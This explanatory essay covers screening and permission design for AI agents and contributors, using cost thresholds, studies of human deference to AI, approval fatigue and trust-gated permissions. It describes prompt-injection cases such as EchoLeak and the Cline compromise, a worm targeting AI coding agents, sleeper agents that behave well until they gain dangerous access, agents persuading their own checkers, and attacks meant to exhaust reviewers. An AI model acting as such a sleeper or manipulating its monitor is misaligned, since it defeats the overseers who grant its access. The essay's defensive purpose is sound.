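Datadog argues that defenders need AI because attackers already use it. Hamsen and colleagues write that attackers are using language models to scale up their operations and that defenders "must also use them to keep pace". Datadog Security Labs' *Autonomous offensive security agents, impactful application flaws, and fwd:cloudsec videos* endorses a similar conclusion from an Anthropic report on 832 accounts linked to malicious cyber activity.

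Volume is the best argument for this position. If a person spent ten minutes on each of Datadog's 10,000 weekly pull requests, reviewing them would take about 1,670 hours a week, or 42 full-time reviewers. Hackerbot-claw opened 16 pull requests across several organisations in four days, and a human attacker would struggle to tailor attacks that quickly. Defenders therefore need a fast check, but it could be a fixed rule. Limited permissions contained the breach at Datadog without any AI. Datadog and Anthropic also sell AI security tools.

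GitHub is considering an AI triage tool that would compare each contribution with the project's own guidelines and show maintainers which to read first. GitHub says such tools should "support decision-making, not replace it". Maintainers know what a project is for and whether they want to look after a new feature for the next ten years, and they have to live with the result. But they stay in control only if they sometimes overrule the tool and have time to read what it ranked low.

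The third position is to avoid AI reviewers altogether. *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* (Lemmer-Webber, 2026) advises open-source developers not to rely on "agent based coding or review tools". Published in March, soon after the Cline compromise, the essay predicts that a worm, a program that copies itself from system to system, will start in a project that uses such tools and spread using the credentials it finds there. Defenders would find the attack harder to recognise because a language model would vary it each time.

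Lemmer-Webber calls AI agents "confused deputy machines". A *confused deputy* is a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf. A project without an AI reviewer has no reviewing agent that outsiders could trick this way. Lemmer-Webber thinks narrower permissions help, "but only so much".

Part of the forecast came true within three months. Constantin (2026) reports in *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* that the worm used stolen credentials to plant malware aimed at AI coding agents. Since the attackers already had the credentials, the attack supports the warning about coding agents more than the one about AI reviewers. The essay's argument is strongest against a reviewer that can run commands or reach credentials, as Cline's could, and much weaker against one that can only return a label.

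### Admit, refuse or review

The earlier rule for refusing newcomers compared two options, but a project can also pay a person to look. Let *p* be the chance that an applicant is malicious, *L* the loss from admitting a malicious one, *B* the loss from refusing a good one, and *h* the cost of a human review. Assume for now that the review always reaches the right answer. The project should choose whichever option has the lowest expected cost:

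| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Admit | p × L |
| Refuse | (1 − p) × B |
| Review | h |

Suppose L is $100,000, B is $100 and h is $50. Admission is cheaper than review only when p × 100,000 is less than 50, which means p is below 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Refusal is cheaper than review only when (1 − p) × 100 is less than 50, which means p is above 50%. A person should review every agent between those two thresholds, which will usually be nearly all of them.

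The project can change this by limiting what a new applicant may do. If a malicious newcomer can cause a loss of at most $1,000, the threshold for automatic admission rises to 5%. If the maximum loss is $100 or less, a review is never worth its cost.

| Loss from a malicious applicant | Admit | Review | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | p below 0.05% | 0.05% to 50% | Above 50% |
| $1,000 | p below 5% | 5% to 50% | Above 50% |
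| $100 | p below 50% | Never | Above 50% |

If a refusal would cost a freelancer $1,000 of work, B is $1,000, and the marketplace should refuse without a review only when p is above 95%.

Limiting permissions also determines whether a screener is useful. In the earlier example, the screener flags 18 of the 20 malicious applicants and 49 of the other 980. That makes p 0.21% among the 933 applicants it passes, two of which are malicious, and 27% among the 67 it flags.

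If each admitted attacker causes a $100,000 loss, a 0.21% chance that a passed applicant is an attacker is still too high for automatic admission. Reviewing all 1,000 applicants costs $50,000. Reviewing only the 67 flagged ones costs $3,350, but the two attackers who get through cost another $200,000. The screener would have to catch almost 98% of attackers at the same false positive rate for its passes to be safe enough to rely on.

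With $1,000 at stake, the same screener works well. The 67 reviews and two missed attackers cost $5,350 in total. Without a screener, the cheapest policy would be to admit everyone, because the 2% base rate is below the 5% threshold. The 20 attackers would then cost $20,000.

### When the estimate is wrong

The rule needs a reliable value for p. Suppose a screener puts an applicant's chance of being malicious at 0.04% when it is really 0.4%. With $100,000 at stake, the project calculates an expected cost of $40 and admits the applicant instead of spending $50 on a review, but the true expected cost is $400. With $1,000 at stake, the true expected cost is only $4, so admission is the right choice despite the tenfold error.

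A low threshold is also much harder to check. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.05% of the applicants it admits are malicious, a project would have to investigate about 6,000 of them and find no attackers. It would need to investigate only 59 for a threshold of 5%. Either result would hold only until attackers changed their methods.

Estimating p from the outcomes of earlier applicants with the same verdict is safer than having an LLM judge write down a probability. Language models frequently misstate their confidence, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government.

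Reviewers make mistakes too. If a reviewer misses a share *m* of malicious applicants, the expected cost of a review rises to

h + p × m × L

The table applies this to an applicant with a 2% chance of being malicious, ignoring good applicants whom the reviewer wrongly refuses.

| Choice | $100,000 at stake | $1,000 at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Review that misses nobody | $50 | $50 |
| Review that misses 20% | $450 | $54 |
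| Review that misses 86% | $1,770 | $67 |
| Refuse | $98 | $98 |
| Admit | $2,000 | $20 |

With $100,000 at stake, refusing this applicant costs less than reviewing them if the reviewer misses more than 2.4% of attackers. A project with tired reviewers and generous permissions would therefore do best to turn away most newcomers. If only $1,000 is at stake, the project can admit newcomers without a review, so tiredness matters much less.

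### Do people correct the AI or go along with it?

A miss rate of 86% is plausible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent, which regularly asked for permission to run commands. At one point, the software replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

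The testers also became less cautious, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no code or data of their own to lose. They were also approving an agent's commands, not vetting a stranger. But Anthropic's figures from ordinary use suggest that how often people refuse depends on what they are asked to approve. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to run a single command. A maintainer may likewise think harder about whether someone should be able to publish releases than about a small request late in a day of many.

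More information helps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge an agent's requests, half of them unsafe. In one example, the agent wants to send a file to an approved auditor, but it has built the file from data that the user said the auditor must not receive. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file came from. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

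| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. The gain from the first display to the last is much larger, but decisions took twice as long, and people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Real reviewers would probably be less alert, because far fewer than half of the requests they see are attacks.

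None of these people saw an AI's verdict. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when reviewers do. In it, 528 people each chose three of five job applicants to interview, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, they chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI favoured a particular racial group, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time, in some circumstances even if they thought its recommendations were poor.

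The candidates were about equally qualified, so people had little reason to overrule the AI on merit. They might resist more if it recommended someone obviously unsuitable, but a skilled attacker won't look that way.

People don't always defer this much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that one group followed incorrect automated advice at a rate of 9.0% and the other at 3.9%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the display and whether people have to answer for the result. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. A maintainer who can accept a verdict with one click but must write a paragraph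 to overrule it has a similar incentive to let mistakes stand.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that reviewers are less likely to over-rely on an AI if they record their own decision before seeing the AI's. It also cites evidence that an AI's explanations can make people rely on it more, unless checking the explanation is easy compared with doing the whole task. A claim that a reviewer can check quickly, such as "This change sends data to an outside address on line 40", is therefore more useful than a page of fluent reasoning about the contributor's motives.

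The other remedy is to ask people less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated an AI guard that sends an agent's riskier actions to a human reviewer. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for a set number of reviews. After that, accuracy falls by two percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When that number was 50, 39% of dangerous actions got through if the guard sent every action to the reviewer, and 22% got through if it sent 72% of actions.

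No people took part, and the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, so 72% is not a target for a real project. The percentages are also high because Turan chose mostly difficult cases. But Anthropic's testers did get worse as requests accumulated, so the basic assumption is reasonable.

People who tire of being asked for approval may also stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reported problems partly to user review. In 80 of them, users had told the software to approve everything automatically.

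### Small permissions first

These results favour a design that doesn't rely on people or AI to judge most newcomers correctly. Every newcomer starts with permissions so limited that misjudging one would do little harm. On a software project, a newcomer might be able to propose a change but not start any automated job that has access to secrets. On a marketplace, a new seller might receive a copy of one dataset with the customers' names removed.

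Fixed rules come next and cover everything that needs no judgement. Ordinary software can check whether the contributor has signed the licence agreement, linked the change to an existing issue and stayed under the limit on open requests.

The screener then reads what is left. It can raise an alarm or send a case to a person, but it can't grant permissions, so an applicant that fools it gets only the small permissions every unflagged newcomer gets. This answers much of Lemmer-Webber's objection, because the screener has hardly any authority to misuse.

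Hamsen and colleagues publish a sample job that shows how to build such a screener. The job uses a model to sort pull requests into three categories by title. Ordinary software writes the title to a file, and the model may read only that file and write only to one other. The software then checks that the answer is one of the three permitted words, and stops if it is not. The access token that can change the pull request's label is available only in the final step, after the model has finished.

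The screener should also read as little persuasive text as possible. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the automated check reads the user's requests and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Including the explanations and the results of earlier commands made the check less accurate. A screener for pull requests could judge the code before it reads the contributor's description.

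The first of the two stages in Anthropic's check wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a set of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. The second stage re-examined the flagged actions, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are rough because the set was so small. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. Anthropic says the check can't replace careful human review of critical systems.

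People should spend their limited time on three groups: applicants the screener flags, a random sample of those it passes, and every applicant requesting access that could do serious damage. The random sample can also expose collusion, but it is the easiest to neglect when the queue is long, so a project should set aside time for it. A team with 15 hours a week could do 30 half-hour reviews and reserve six for random checks.

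If the other 24 aren't enough, the team can reduce permissions instead of reading faster. In the example above, cutting the possible loss from $1,000 to $500 raises the threshold for automatic admission from 5% to 10%, so fewer cases need human review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft similarly wants to refer only uncertain or higher-impact actions to people. It also warns of attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests.

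Audits need records, and many teams don't keep them. Only 20% of the developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited what their agents did. Reid and colleagues recommend testing the reviewers too, by asking them to reconstruct what happened in a finished case and measuring what they missed. Applicants who lose access still need a way to appeal to someone other than the original reviewer.

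Small permissions can add up to a large one. Auth0's *Agents Can Either Be Useful or Secure* gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker's email could make the assistant collect private files and send them out through Microsoft's own domains, even though the assistant had permission for each step. A project should therefore estimate L for everything an applicant could do with its combined permissions, including those of any other accounts it controls. Auth0, which sells software for managing permissions, recommends granting permissions for one task at a time and letting them expire soon afterwards.

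Revoking a permission doesn't undo what the applicant did with it. Reid and colleagues note that once data or a binding commitment has passed to another organisation, the first can't reverse the transfer alone. Merging code into a widely used library is similar, because the code can do the same harm whatever access the contributor has. A project can give a stranger permission to propose changes almost automatically, but the decision to merge a change still carries the full $100,000 risk and needs a careful person to make it.

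### Permissions tied to trust

New agents that start with little access need a way to earn more. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations could treat an agent more like an apprentice and build up evidence about it over time, though they note that nobody can punish an AI or hold it accountable as they could an employee. *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, an October 2026 proposal by Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, turns the apprentice idea into a formula for deciding at every step which permissions an agent keeps.

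The proposal targets a *sleeper*, an agent that behaves well until it has earned dangerous permissions. It scores five kinds of trust separately, including whether the agent's claims are accurate and whether it behaves cooperatively. Each score works like the beta reputation score, except that old evidence gradually fades and each failure counts more than a success. If an agent passes a share *ρ* of its checks and a failure counts *ω* times as much as a success, its score settles at

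ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ))

With ω = 3, an agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at 0.75, and one that passes 30% settles at about 0.13.

The system gives the most weight to the weakest of the five scores when it combines them, so an agent can't make up for false claims by being agreeable. Each permission requires a minimum combined score, and some also require a minimum score for particular kinds of trust. If the agent falls below either minimum, it loses the permission at once.

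Besides the formula above, Nipu and colleagues prove that the combined score can never exceed the weakest score multiplied by a constant. With equal weights and the settings in their simulation, that constant is about 1.31. An agent therefore loses any permission that requires a combined score of 0.55 once its accuracy score falls below 0.42, however cooperative it seems.

The evidence about speed comes from a simulation of one agent, run 400 times without a real language model. At step 80, the agent's accuracy dropped from about 90% to 30% while its behaviour stayed agreeable. The system withdrew the dangerous permission 3.1 steps later on average.

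That is less impressive than it sounds, because by the paper's formula three steps would lower the accuracy score only from 0.75 to about 0.7. The combined score must already have been close to the threshold, so an honest agent with a few unlucky checks might lose its permission almost as quickly. A lower threshold would spare more honest agents but give a sleeper more time.

The proofs also assume that an informative check exists for each kind of trust, and finding such checks is the hardest part of screening. If an LLM judge supplies them, an applicant that can fool the judge can raise its own score. The formula also gives no warning about an agent that passes every check until it steals something. A marketplace could use such a system to widen a seller's access from one dataset to twenty, but a person should still decide who gets access to the payroll.
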